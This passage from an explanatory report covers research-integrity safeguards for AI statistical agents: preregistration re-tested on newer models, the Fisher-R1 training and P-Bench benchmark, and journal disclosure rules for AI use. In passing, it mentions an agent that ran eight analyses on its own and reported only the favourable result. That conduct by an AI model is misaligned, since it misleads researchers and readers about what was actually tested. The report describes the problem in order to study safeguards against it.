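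Switching to the next model would have blocked 17 of 23 hacks in the review task (73.9 per cent) and 32 of 44 in the diary task (72.7 per cent). Thomas and colleagues also followed their own procedure and registered their plan on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on it.

The diary result is less impressive than it looks because 53 per cent is a low threshold. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31 per cent of the time. In the published results, 24 per cent of all usable combinations of model and configuration reached the threshold, and 27 per cent of hacks carried over to the next model. A configuration that had hacked one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to hack the next, which suggests that many of these hacks were luck. Committing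 to one configuration and measuring again removes luck, but a fresh sample of diaries might have done so without a new model. The review task is better evidence, because 12 per cent of combinations were hacks and 26 per cent of hacks carried over. Some configurations therefore did have a lasting bias, and the procedure still blocked most hacks.

A researcher can also get past a procedure that blocks three-quarters of hacks by secretly registering several. If each hack has a 27 per cent chance of carrying over, a researcher who registers four independent ones has about a 72 per cent chance that at least one will work. Thomas and colleagues reply that registries have some defences, such as flagging near-duplicate submissions or eventually making every registration public. Choosing the configuration strategically helps the researcher only a little, since the procedure still blocked at least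 60 per cent of hacks.

Waiting for a newer model without committing to a plan would not be enough. At least one of the 11 configurations hacked four of the six models released after the registration. The median wait for this set of companies is only about ten days. In the diary task, the procedure made real effects no harder to detect than measuring again on the same model did. Both tasks offered only two possible labels, though, so results may differ in studies that need scores or free text.

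The method helps little with an analysis like the tutoring one, which uses existing test scores. A researcher can search those scores for a favourable result with any software, and a new model would only reanalyse the same scores.

### Training an agent to test hypotheses

Locking an analysis to its plan doesn't make a poor statistical method valid, so another approach is to train the agent to choose better methods. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, to do this. They also built P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. Each task supplies a hypothesis and a dataset, and the agent must choose a test, run it, report a p-value and decide whether to reject the hypothesis of no effect. In one task, a few extreme tumours made two unrelated measurements look strongly related. GPT-5.4 identified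 the extreme values but still fitted an ordinary regression and wrongly reported a significant relationship. Fisher-R1 used a rank-based method, which extreme values affect much less, and found no significant relationship.

The training used simulated datasets, for which code could calculate the reference answer. The models first learned from 3,851 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and then practised on their own for a reward:

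reward = 0.9 × exp(−|z(p) − z(p*)|) + 0.1 × c.

Here p is the agent's p-value, p* is the reference value, and c is 1 if the agent's decision is right and 0 if wrong. The function z converts a p-value into a standard score, capped at 5, so that the difference between 0.1 and 0.001 counts for more than the difference between 0.6 and 0.5. If the reference value is 0.03 and the agent reports 0.24, the scores are 2.17 and 1.18 and the decision is wrong, so the reward is about 0.33 out of 1. An answer with no code gets a reward of 0. A low p-value does not in itself raise the reward, which is sensible in a system meant to discourage p-hacking.

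The table shows the percentage of tasks each model got right in a single attempt. A "close p-value" also requires the right decision and a standard score within 0.5 of the reference.

| Model | Easy: right decision | Easy: close p-value | Hard: right decision | Hard: close p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, before training | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| Fisher-R1-14B, after training | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |
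| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |

The training clearly helped, and it brought a small model roughly level with GPT-5.4, which was released in March 2026, but performance is still poor. Guessing would get half the decisions right, and on the hard tasks Fisher-R1 came close to the reference p-value only a third of the time. Some of those misses may be defensible analyses, since Miao and colleagues accept that several methods can suit one hypothesis. In one run of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version, they attributed 78 of the 213 failures to a badly specified model or design and 65 to mishandled flaws in the data.

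P-Bench doesn't test for most of what went wrong in the tutoring analysis. The sample tasks in Miao and colleagues' paper mark which variable is the outcome and which is the treatment or target, so the agent has little left to interpret in the question. The benchmark also doesn't assess correction for multiple tests, so an agent with a perfect score could still run eight valid tests and report only the best one.

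### What journals and funders require

Locks and gates are voluntary, and the rules already in force mostly concern disclosure. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. According to its *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI, and authors should describe how they used it. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* provides a declaration in which authors name the tool and their reason for using it. A tutoring paper could comply by stating that the authors used an agent for the statistical analysis, without revealing any departures from the plan.

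Some journals ask for more. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Philippine ear, nose and throat surgery journal PJOHNS, requires authors who use AI for analysis or code to describe this in both the abstract and the methods section. They should also provide the full prompt, the date and time, and the tool's version. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* reported that the *Science* family of journals introduced a similar requirement for the full prompt and version in November 2023, though the policy may have changed since.

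Disclosing the full prompt would reveal a request for a favourable result, but not a search that the agent carried out by itself. In its *Information Note to Authors on the Use of AI in Article Preparation*, a journal on the Turkish platform DergiPark asks for more. Authors whose studies use language models are to report their prompts in sequence, with any changes they made after seeing the first outputs. This comes closer to revealing a search, because a researcher who reworded a prompt until the result looked right would have to report the rewordings.

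US funders asked for less as of July 2025, according to Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing* (2025). The National Science Foundation suggested that applicants indicate their use of AI in project descriptions, and the Defense Department had no specific rule on disclosing it in research.

A worldwide standard for disclosing AI use in journal articles is still only a proposal. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for a second round of consultation, which ran from July to October 2026, with a third planned. Authors would have to disclose any use of AI that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement", even if a person later checked the result. Repeated small uses could together require disclosure. The draft sorts uses into 18 kinds of task, including the analysis plan, computer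 code and quantitative analysis.

The tutoring analysis would meet that threshold, but readers couldn't tell from the name of the task that the agent ran eight models. They would need logs or a description of the checks, and Weaver and colleagues report that the people they consulted disagreed about whether to ask for either. Some want authors to explain how they verified the AI's output, while others consider the burden excessive. Saving an agent's log takes little effort, so most of the burden would fall on whoever has to read it.
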